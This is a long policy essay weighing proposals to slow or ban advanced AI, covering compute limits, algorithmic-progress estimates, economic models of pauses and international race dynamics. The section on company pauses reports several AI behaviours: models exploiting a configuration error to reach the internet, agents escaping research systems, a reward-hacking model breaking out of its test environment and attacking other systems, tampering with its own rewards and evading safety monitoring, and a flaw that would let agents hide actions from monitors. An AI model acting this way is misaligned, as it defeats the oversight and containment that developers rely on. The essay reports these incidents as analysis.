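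By this reasoning, skill at AI research might matter much more than general capability, which is why Forethought's proposal for an international project targets the automation of that research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that if the feedback loop between better AI and better AI research can run without more hardware, capabilities could rise very quickly. If research skill does matter that much more, a general slowdown would restrain a lot of work that contributes little to the danger.

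Researchers disagree about whether the loop would sustain itself. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, describes the usual model. Its main parameter measures how much software improvement a given increase in research effort produces. If the parameter is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a faster one; if it is below 1, the process dies out. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

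Evidence also suggests that AI research itself needs big training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that researchers needed large amounts of computation to develop and validate the most important ones. If this remains true, limits on large general-purpose runs would also hinder an AI that automates research, which supports the MIRI approach.

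The premise is plausible for AI built with current methods, though its target may be too broad. It could fail if someone found an approach that needed far less computing power. Scher and his co-authors concede that their agreement would not be robust to such a discovery.

### The unknown danger point

Scher and colleagues would limit computation only as a substitute for limiting what models can do, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous. Barnett thinks governments may recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

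The argument for a wide safety margin is that governments can raise a limit that turns out to be too low, but may have no remedy for one that was too high, because a dangerous model could already have been trained and copied. Ignorance alone would not justify the margin, since governments could equally well set a high limit and lower it if something went wrong. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a developer that honestly deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival country that no copy survived.

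Experience with existing models reduces the uncertainty somewhat. By the time of the draft, dozens of models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP had been in use without causing a catastrophe, so that much training was probably safe with the algorithms of 2025. Scher and his co-authors agree, and they chose that level partly to leave a buffer below the dangerous one. But a model that can speed up the creation of a dangerous successor might look harmless for a long time. Scher's group wrote that the AIs of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. A year later, Barnett warned that companies were racing to automate AI research and might soon have catastrophically dangerous models.

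Someone can accept all this and still not want a slowdown yet. Barnett himself recommends tracking AI chips, keeping chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, developing ways to monitor chips, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and starting talks with China. He says these measures do not amount to a halt. They would keep a halt possible without much sacrifice, which makes them attractive to people who are unsure about the danger. But they do nothing about improvements in algorithms, which Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse.

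### How quickly better algorithms erode a limit

Scher and his co-authors cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. Unlike a limit on explosive yield, however, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become less restrictive over time, because developers learn to do more with the same amount of compute.

If algorithmic progress divides the computation needed for a given capability by g each year, a training run of C FLOP t years from now will match a run of C × g^t FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a g of 3, from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and others. Three years of such progress multiply a run's effective computation by 27, so a developer who stayed at the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP could build what would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, which is well above the Sanders and Casar threshold.

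Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho's data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training. For each of several capability levels, its author drew a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The median slope implies a g of 16, and an average weighted by the author's judgement gives about 60. The author expected about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The Epoch AI essay gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and counts better training data as part of the progress. It also reports a lower figure, 2.23, from experiments on how different designs scale.

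| Source of the estimate | Yearly factor g | Value of a 10^24 FLOP run after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling experiments reported by Epoch AI | 2.23 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 5.7 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^27 | 2.0 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | 16 | 4.1 × 10^27 | 1.7 |
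| MIRI Technical Governance Team, forecast | 20 | 8 × 10^27 | 1.5 |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | 60 | 2.2 × 10^29 | 1.1 |

The last column matters because nobody would monitor runs below 10^22 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would take a little over four years before an unsupervised owner of sixteen H100s could do in a week what the agreement prohibits today. To prevent this, the coalition would have to shrink the largest unmonitored cluster at the same rate, and within three years the allowance would be less than one chip. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, the allowance would fall below one chip in about fifteen months. Eventually inspectors would need to watch home computers, which Scher and his co-authors doubt is possible and consider morally undesirable. They conclude that governments have to slow algorithmic progress itself.

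No single row deserves much weight. At 60 times a year, sixteen H100s could, after three years, match one of today's 10^24 FLOP runs in about five minutes, which is hard to believe. The data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress in a similar way, fits a line wherever at least three models qualify. The error bars on the estimates collected in the Epoch AI essay run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Developers may also tune newer models to do well on benchmarks, which would exaggerate the improvement. One commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considered its figure an overestimate.

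More importantly, a ban might change the rate of algorithmic progress. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of what looks like steady invention may come from using a few inventions at ever larger scale. Two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale: the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, on which today's chatbots run, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more computation in larger training runs. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from all changes is more than 20,000 times, of which all the other discoveries together contributed a factor of only about 3.

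If this is right, a cap on training would slow the erosion, because developers could no longer benefit from greater scale. It would also prevent the large experiments researchers have used to find and test new methods. The evidence is not strong, though. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result at 10^23 is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The Epoch AI essay also points out that models have improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, probably because of better data.

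Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may be another source of gains that a ban would limit. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. A small model trained this way can match the best existing model, but it probably can't go far beyond the model it was trained on. Under the MIRI draft, the best models to train on would be those that already exist. Some of the measured progress would then let developers achieve existing capabilities with less computation, without bringing superintelligence much closer.

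This suggests that limits would erode more slowly under a ban than they do now, but they would probably still erode. New ideas can also arrive in jumps. Ho's paper credits the transformer with cutting the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress at once. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same example in *Why a research ban?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't know whether superintelligence needs one more breakthrough or five, so they want to make it illegal to publish better AI algorithms. They expect this to deter perhaps 99.9% of people, but give no evidence for this figure.

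The more slowly a training cap loses its effectiveness, the weaker the case for restricting research too. Restricting research would have more spillover, because it would affect universities, journals and chip designers, while a training cap affects the few companies and governments that can afford very large runs.

### A safety margin with no stated limit

A critic could object that the argument proves too much. If nobody knows where the danger begins, and any advance might bring it closer, no safety margin is certain to be wide enough. The same reasoning could justify lowering the limit from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 and then 10^20, or stopping statistics research because it might one day improve an algorithm.

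The objection has less force against the draft's numerical limits on training, because Scher and colleagues give reasons for them. They write that models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far appeared harmless, that nearly all hobbyists would be unaffected by the sixteen-chip allowance, and that much smaller clusters would be very hard to find.

The research limits are much more open-ended. Scher and his co-authors want to be able to extend them to other approaches that seem likely to lead to superintelligence, such as brain-inspired AI and connectomics, which maps the connections between nerve cells. A neuroscience project could therefore become restricted because of what it might teach AI developers. A division of the technical body could change the definition of restricted research as conditions changed, and the body's director could impose urgent changes at once. These urgent changes would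 lapse after thirty days unless the council that governs the agreement approved them, and the United States and China would each have a veto on that council. The need for approval is a real check on the officials, but researchers still could not know in advance how far the restrictions could go.

Supporters can reply that they need only weigh the reduction in risk against the lost benefits at each step. Suppose, with invented figures, that lowering the limit from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP reduces the catastrophe probability, meaning the chance that advanced AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity, by 1 percentage point. A further cut to 10^23 might reduce it by only 0.01 points but give up just as many benefits. Someone could consistently support the first cut and reject the second. This answers the charge that the argument justifies stopping everything, but it requires supporters to estimate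 the danger at different compute limits, so they cannot rely only on the claim that nobody knows how likely it is.

The draft does limit how long the restrictions would last. Scher and his co-authors suggest that governments might lift them once researchers had spent years solving problems in AI alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and had agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. But a temporary ban could still cover too much while it lasted.

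### Yudkowsky and Soares on what people would miss

In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that most people would hardly notice a ban on advanced AI research. Chatbots and self-driving cars could stay, and ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". They concede that the world would miss out on the improvements between today's AI and AI that could kill everyone, but write that society is "mostly not clamoring for those developments". People do want new medicines, and Yudkowsky and Soares support exceptions for medical AI, provided it has adequate oversight and avoids dangerous generality.

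They do not generally favour slowing technology down. They think the United States regulates housing and nuclear power too heavily, and that its Food and Drug Administration causes more deaths by delaying medicines than it prevents by keeping dangerous ones off the market. To people who fear that an AI ban would slow the world too much, they recommend speeding it up elsewhere, by building nuclear power plants and letting biochemists do more experiments to make people healthier.

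The lack of public demand is weak evidence that the loss would be small, because people rarely demand something before they know what it can do. Penicillin is an example, which Grace (2022) uses to make a different point in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year around that time. Few people were clamouring for penicillin in 1930, and its delay was still a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that society does not clamour for the bold experiments they recommend in other fields, so they can hardly treat a lack of clamour as a reason to do without something.

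Speeding up other fields is a better answer to people who worry about progress in general than to those who want the particular benefits of AI. Governments could build more nuclear plants whether or not they banned advanced AI. The extra plants would make up for the ban only if they wouldn't have been built without it, perhaps because politicians offered them as part of the same deal. Yudkowsky and Soares don't argue that this would happen.

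### Katja Grace's case for slowing AI

Grace wrote her essay in December 2022, when people who worried about extinction from AI seldom considered slowing it down. She found this odd, because the same people were willing to attempt very hard technical problems to make AI safe. She guesses that some efforts to slow AI soon would be worthwhile, but says she could go either way. Her main claim is that people should take the idea seriously.

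Her definition of slowing dangerous AI explicitly includes reducing the speed of all AI progress, for instance through less funding, as well as moving effort into safer work or halting some kinds of research until people are confident they are safe. She thinks even a year or two could be valuable, because a one-year delay gives the world eight billion person-years, and only a tiny share of that time has to go into useful preparation. International relations and public opinion can also change quickly, so a short delay might create the chance of a longer one.

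Grace comes closest to welcoming badly aimed restrictions when she considers the worry that regulators don't understand AI. She replies that if the aim is to slow a broad area of activity, ignorant regulation does that every day, usually by accident. She argues that making something work takes more knowledge than obstructing it. She tentatively expects poorly aimed efforts around AI to slow AI progress overall.

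To show that societies often hold back valuable technologies, she mentions that the Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example supports her claim that restraint is possible, but it also illustrates the harm that critics of a broad ban fear, and she says the caution in such cases was probably excessive. A clumsy rule to slow AI may also hold back its useful applications.

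Grace expects the loss to be limited because narrow AI and further uses of current techniques could still do a lot for medicine and longevity. She acknowledges that others disagree.

She also disputes the assumption that a country that slows down loses to its rivals. In one of her models, two players each decide whether to build advanced AI, at a cost of 1 unit. If only one builds and the world survives, the builder takes 10 units from the other. If the AI destroys everything, both players lose 10, whoever built it. With a 50% chance of destruction, building alone has an expected payoff of −1, which is worse than the 0 each player gets if neither builds. If the other player builds, the expected payoff is −6 for building and −10 for not building. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

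If the probability of catastrophe is p instead of 50%, a player who builds alone gets 9 − 20p, so a player whose rival holds back should also hold back when p is above 45%. Grace stresses that her numbers are made up and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building AI. If each player lost 1,000 units from destruction instead of 10, the 45% threshold would fall to about 0.9%. But if the rival is building anyway, the player should join in unless p is above 90%, however bad destruction would be, because holding back doesn't prevent it. The model therefore supports an agreement to slow down together much more strongly than a slowdown by one country.

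### Accepting a slowdown and wanting one

If general capability leads to superintelligence, the point at which it becomes dangerous is unknown, and better algorithms weaken every limit, then a ban affecting only superintelligence would be hard to write and might not work. It does not follow that slower progress in ordinary AI is desirable. Someone who believed all three claims would still choose the narrow ban if it were as effective as a broader one.

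Most of the authors discussed here regard the loss this way. Scher and his co-authors call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and Barnett wants governments to permit the benefits of AI that is not catastrophically dangerous. Grace is more comfortable with slowing AI in general, but her reason is that advanced AI might destroy humanity. None of these authors, including Yudkowsky and Soares, argues that losing the benefits would be good.

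A supporter of a ban can regret lost medicines and still want general AI to progress more slowly. Scher and colleagues note that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse of AI and conflict between countries, and that "others may support a halt even if they are not concerned with misalignment". Together with Grace's case for slowing AI generally, this suggests a stronger argument than either makes outright. A slower pace would be desirable even if superintelligence never arrived, because near-frontier AI could change work, crime and warfare faster than institutions can respond.

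This stronger argument is also harder to defend. Supporters who accept a slowdown as a side effect can weigh its harm against the risk of extinction, which may outweigh almost anything. That risk does not help justify choosing a slowdown over a narrow ban that prevents superintelligence equally well, because both bans remove it. The benefits of more orderly change in employment, security and politics would have to exceed the value of everything near-frontier AI would have provided sooner, and also what governments could achieve with targeted rules, such as limits on military uses or support for people who lose their jobs. Those benefits would also depend on people using the extra time to prepare.

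## Whether slower progress would make AI safer

Slower progress makes AI safer only if something useful happens in the extra time. Safety researchers might learn how to control models that developers have not yet built. Legislators, regulators and AI companies might catch up with the technology. Existing models might fail in ways that warn people about stronger ones before anyone builds them. But safety researchers may need the models that a slowdown postpones, developers may stockpile chips and advance quickly when it ends, and rivals may not slow down.

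### When a pause pays

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the Texas A&M economist Li Gan (2026), compares what safety researchers learn during a pause with the danger of the AI that already exists. Gan models the time between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which comes close to superintelligence in the strict sense. In Gan's scenario, a company working at full speed gets from the first to the second in 18 months. It gives half of its computing power to research on more capable models, 5% to safety research and the rest to its customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

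The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger as a hazard, which is the chance per month of losing control, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly hazard of having a model of a given capability in use, and k is the hazard of each further unit of capability, which comes from training a model whose properties nobody knows yet. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves the hazard. If the monthly hazards add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.386, which gives a probability of 75%.

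During a pause nobody gains capability, so only h remains. The existing model stays in use and stays dangerous, though less so as researchers learn. What they learn also makes every later model safer. The value of one more month is therefore

mA − w

where m is the knowledge that a month of research adds, A is the cumulative hazard still to come, and w is the monthly hazard of the current model. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.00235, so a month's pause saves 0.117 of cumulative hazard. It saves 0.255 if the company moves the computers it used for capability research to safety work, which more than doubles the speed of learning. The table adds the results of a one-month pause, worked out from the same formulas.

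| Safety research during the pause | Speed of learning | Value of the first month | Catastrophe probability after a one-month pause at the start | Month when a pause stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its usual 5% of computing power | 1 | 0.117 | 72% | 15.9 |
| Also gets the computing power freed from capability research | 2.16 | 0.255 | 68% | 16.7 |
| Gets nothing, because all computing power serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | 74% | 14.8 |

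A pause becomes less valuable as the current model becomes more dangerous. By month 15.9, about two-thirds of the original hazard still lies ahead, but the current model adds about 0.08 a month, some 35 times as much as at the start. That is as much as a month of research removes, so waiting any longer increases the total danger.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a ban's side effects. A law that stops or discourages large training runs doesn't make companies spend the freed computing power on safety, and they can earn money by selling it to customers. Even with Gan's assumption that developers would still learn something from watching their models in use, a pause of this kind is worth about half as much as one in which safety research carries on as usual, and less than a quarter as much as one that redirects the computing power to safety.

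### What the numbers inherit from the scenario

Most of these figures come from assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI progress. The same example includes a judgement that strict safety rules could reduce the probability to about 40%. Gan treated those rules as a 12-month pause at the start and chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause would give exactly 40%. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would nearly halve the risk, because Gan assumed it would. The 0.117 is the same assumption expressed for a single month.

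The 75% is also much higher than many other estimates. Gan mentions that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%. Scaling the hazard down to 25% while keeping productivity the same cuts the value of the first month from 0.117 to about 0.024. A pause still stops being worthwhile at the same date, because the danger of waiting shrinks in proportion.

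Whether an early pause helps at all depends less on these guesses. At the start, the current model's monthly hazard is only 0.17% of the hazard still to come, so a pause helps if a month of research removes more than 0.17% of that later hazard, about a fiftieth of what Gan assumes. This holds only if early models are nearly harmless compared with later ones and lessons from them still apply to their successors.

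The result for month 16 is more fragile. Gan counts danger only until the final milestone, as if it ended there. If the final model stayed dangerous, new knowledge would be useful for longer, and a late pause could still be worthwhile. The calendar date of month 16 is also unknown, because the count starts when AI fully automates software engineering.

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. Gan shows how much this matters by asking whether a regulator could guarantee a hazard below 0.049 a month without delaying any milestone by more than a year. Researchers would have to cut the final model's hazard by a factor of 57, or about 5.8 halvings. At the assumed productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If research is half as productive, the minimum rises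 to about 34 months and no policy can meet both limits.

### What the companies did with their pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026, so there is now some evidence of what developers do with extra time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an early case, in which limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. A fast-moving developer can do this too, but has less time before the next model arrives.

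A larger pause followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Engineers used the time to isolate training computers from the internet, test their defences by attacking them, and extend automated monitoring to more training runs. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first. It admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

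OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's new model, Astra, respects safety restrictions far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, staff gave each model very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits the improvement to several long-running research efforts, so it is not evidence that holding back the run improved safety.

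Less than a month after the restart, another OpenAI model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. The company paused training again, this time for 11 days. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

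Outside inspectors work more slowly than a company's own engineers. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. An 11-day pause gives engineers time to repair software, but leaves outsiders little time to check the repairs and legislators no time to act.

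Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose a training pause, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company stopped its higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. Engineers built a monitor that blocks escape attempts. Most of the training then resumed, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them.

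Anthropic's earlier freeze, in April, is better evidence that pace itself can be the problem. By spring, its staff were creating training environments (simulated tasks with scoring rules) faster than its review system could check them. Many had flaws that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

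To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems to get a higher score. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This links the month's work to safer behaviour, although the company ran the experiment itself and only in simulation.

The April freeze did not prevent the break-ins. Anthropic thinks it overlooked the risks of tests run by outside partners, and it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that monitoring gets harder as models advance. So short pauses have helped these companies fix known weaknesses but have not given them a reliable way to find unknown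 ones.

### Whether safety research needs stronger models

Castro, the think-tank president who opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, wants safety research to proceed alongside more capable AI, and there is a good argument for this. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model by using it, and a model that gives up sooner might never have shown them. Stronger models can also do more of the safety research. As Gan notes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models have made this research far more productive than it was a few years ago.

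But a pause would leave researchers with the strongest existing models, which still have many unsolved problems. A month after disclosing the break-ins, Anthropic had not established whether its models knew that they had reached the real internet, or whether they deliberately ignored the signs. Researchers can study that with existing models, and would need stronger ones only for problems that first appear at a higher level of capability.

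Gan's model compares pausing early with pausing later, when safety research may be more productive. In the model, a company pauses for 12 months, moves its research computers to safety research, and then follows its original path a year late. If safety research stays equally productive throughout, pausing at the start is best and cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. An immediate pause is still best if stronger models make the research three times as productive by the end. Waiting is noticeably better only if, in addition, half of what researchers learn becomes useless as models advance. The best pause then starts in month 9.2 and reduces the probability by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate pause.

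So an immediate pause gets about 94% of the benefit even in the case that most favours waiting. But the tripling is only an illustration. If a crucial problem appeared only in much stronger models, a year of early research might contribute almost nothing to solving it. In Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence, a later pause can also be worth more than an early one.

A badly drafted ban might obstruct safety research more directly. The Sanders and Casar bill reportedly treats the ability to deceive humans as a precursor of superintelligence. Anthropic's experiment produced a model that repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring and was willing to tamper with its own rewards. If the bill makes a precursor illegal on its own, researchers could face prison for creating the kind of model they most need to study. Even a small legal risk might deter universities from such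 experiments.

### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Companies can keep buying chips while training is paused. In Gan's scenario, the company has four times as much computing power after a year's pause. If it then devotes half to capability research, as before, it reaches the final milestone about 11 months after the pause ends. Without the pause, it would have taken 18 months, so the pause delays the milestone by only about five months.

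This sudden catch-up lowers the risk in the model even if safety researchers learn nothing. The company adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard while it waits, but later avoids 0.201 because it spends less time with each dangerous AI model as capabilities catch up. The probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The pause has to start before month 12.8 to reduce the risk, because after that the existing AI model is too dangerous to keep during a pause.

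This result depends on the model's assumption that gaining a given amount of capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, which many supporters of a slowdown would reject. If a rapid jump is more dangerous than a gradual climb, for instance because testers have less time with each new model, the catch-up could increase the risk. Gan acknowledges this, and the AI Futures Project warns that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ends.

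A steady slowdown has the opposite problem, because the company spends longer at every level of capability. If it permanently limits capability research to 7.7% of its computing power and raises safety research to 25%, it needs 30 months to reach the final milestone. The extra time raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing. But in ten versions of the scenario where safety research does work, each with different assumptions about how, comparable limits lower the probability by between 15 and 71 points.

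Governments could prevent a jump by controlling how fast developers resume. Gan describes a company that resumes with an eighth of its computing power devoted to capability research instead of half, and so reaches every milestone exactly a year late. It can use the rest for safety work or to serve customers. A conditional ban would need a similar rule once its conditions are met. The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence does not include one.

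Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate regardless of the law. A long ban might slow the growth, because companies that cannot train larger models have less reason to buy chips. But they would still want chips to serve customers, and other firms could develop better ways to use them.

### Rivals who keep going

In ITIF's statement on the Sanders and Casar bill, Castro predicts that China "will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does". He argues that a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, has made the same argument about the Statement on Superintelligence. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount the institute's main example in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Shortly after the statement appeared, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba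 announced a plan to invest more than $53 billion and develop superintelligence.

Companies face similar pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused some training later that year, but only after its models had caused incidents. It now wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing".

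Supporters of a ban accept much of the objection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it "might buy around six months" before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both agreed to pause, somebody else would probably reach the same point in a couple of years unless the two countries enforced the agreement worldwide. This is why the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues aims to cover every country.

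A companion model allows a little more time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a rival six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped. The rival initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's work, and has less to learn as it gets closer. The six-month gap and the 12 months are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, and the 81% results from the settings Gan chose to match them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

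If rivals do rely so heavily on the leader, slowing down is much less risky for the leader than stopping. In the model, the leader could cut capability research from 50% of its computing power to about 0.9% and still stay in first place. But its lead would shrink, and slowing at the wrong time could make the world less safe. Capping the leader's monthly risk of causing a catastrophe lowers its own total risk but raises the world's. This is because the cap slows the leader mainly towards the end, when the rival can catch up and have very capable models but much less safety knowledge.

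A 12-month joint pause reduces the probability of global catastrophe only slightly more than a unilateral one. The probability is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do. A joint pause can last longer, however, and one of 24 months reduces the probability to 7%. These figures depend on the assumption that once one country reaches the final milestone, AI in the other country stops being dangerous too. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until that country also reaches the milestone, the probability is 79% even with a 24-month joint pause.

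Agreements also become harder to keep as both countries accumulate chips, because a secret project can catch up with the leader faster and inspectors have less time to discover it. Such a project can catch up in 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

Gan illustrates the consequences with invented payoffs. A country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if both race. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both race again. A 32% chance of timely discovery therefore makes cheating no better than complying. As the time available to detect cheating shrinks, inspections must become more intensive to maintain that chance, and after 18.9 months they cost more than the countries gain from cooperating. If both also commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement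 can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends it to 31.8 months. All three periods are shorter than the decades the MIRI draft allows for.

Roussel and colleagues argue that countries might nevertheless stop out of self-interest. In their model, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that harms both. If the states consider that catastrophe bad enough compared with the benefits of winning, each does best to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, each prefers to pause if it trusts the other to do the same, as in Katja Grace's model. A pause also becomes more attractive when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence is possible.

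Roussel and his co-authors concede that conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, but they think governments are becoming more worried. They cite scientists' statements and polls, including a 2023 poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Such statements and polls are weak evidence of what the governments that would have to agree believe, and Trump has since promised to encourage superintelligence. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at FLI, which launched the Statement on Superintelligence.

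Their model also supports critics of a unilateral ban. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are almost level, because a small advantage can then decide who wins. An American ban that slowed near-frontier AI while China continued would bring the countries closer to level. Gan's results also support the critics. A rival with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so inspectors would have to work about 2.7 times as intensively to deter cheating. An American slowdown might persuade China that the United States was serious about an agreement, but the longer it lasted without one, the harder an agreement would be to enforce.

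## What is lost if near-frontier AI arrives later

If a ban delays more capable AI, people who could have benefited from it have to wait, and some of them will die first. The journalist Kelsey Piper made this argument in 2023, after prominent calls for a moratorium on AI development. She wrote that about 150,000 people die every day, and that nearly all of those deaths are in some sense preventable with advanced enough medicine. Five million families a year bury a child under five.

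Piper's argument depends on human researchers being scarce. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and every field has useful problems that nobody has time to study. If AI could do these researchers' jobs, it would run in enough copies to give the world hundreds of millions of researchers, all better than the best humans. Piper thinks that if a cure for cancer would otherwise arrive in 2200, such AI would have a good chance of finding one within years.

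She still wants AI to develop much more slowly, because she thinks the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is too high. Her grandparents were in their nineties when she wrote, and she believed that faster AI might be their best chance of living more than a few years longer. She was criticising people who argue for caution by calling AI a trivial toy. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to doing this when they play down what people would miss.

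Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicts in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. Those 5 to 10 years begin only once somebody has built what he calls powerful AI, as the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) makes clear.

It is therefore too early to say whether Amodei was right. In his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further. If it arrived in 2027, the compressed century would end between 2032 and 2037. In September 2026 he told the United Nations Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. By then he had also called for slower AI development. He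 and Piper expect enormous medical benefits but still want a slower pace because they think the same capabilities could cause a catastrophe.

Daniel Castro, a think-tank president, draws the opposite conclusion. In December 2025 he argued against banning superintelligence in The Dispatch. According to ITIF's summary, he wrote that AI already drives breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. He would rather have governments monitor incidents and audit high-risk systems. In a statement on the Sanders and Casar bill, which ITIF published in September 2026, he calls AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. But a ban would mostly delay future benefits, and he too can only predict those, writing that more capable AI "could" accelerate medical breakthroughs.

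### Which losses count as spillover

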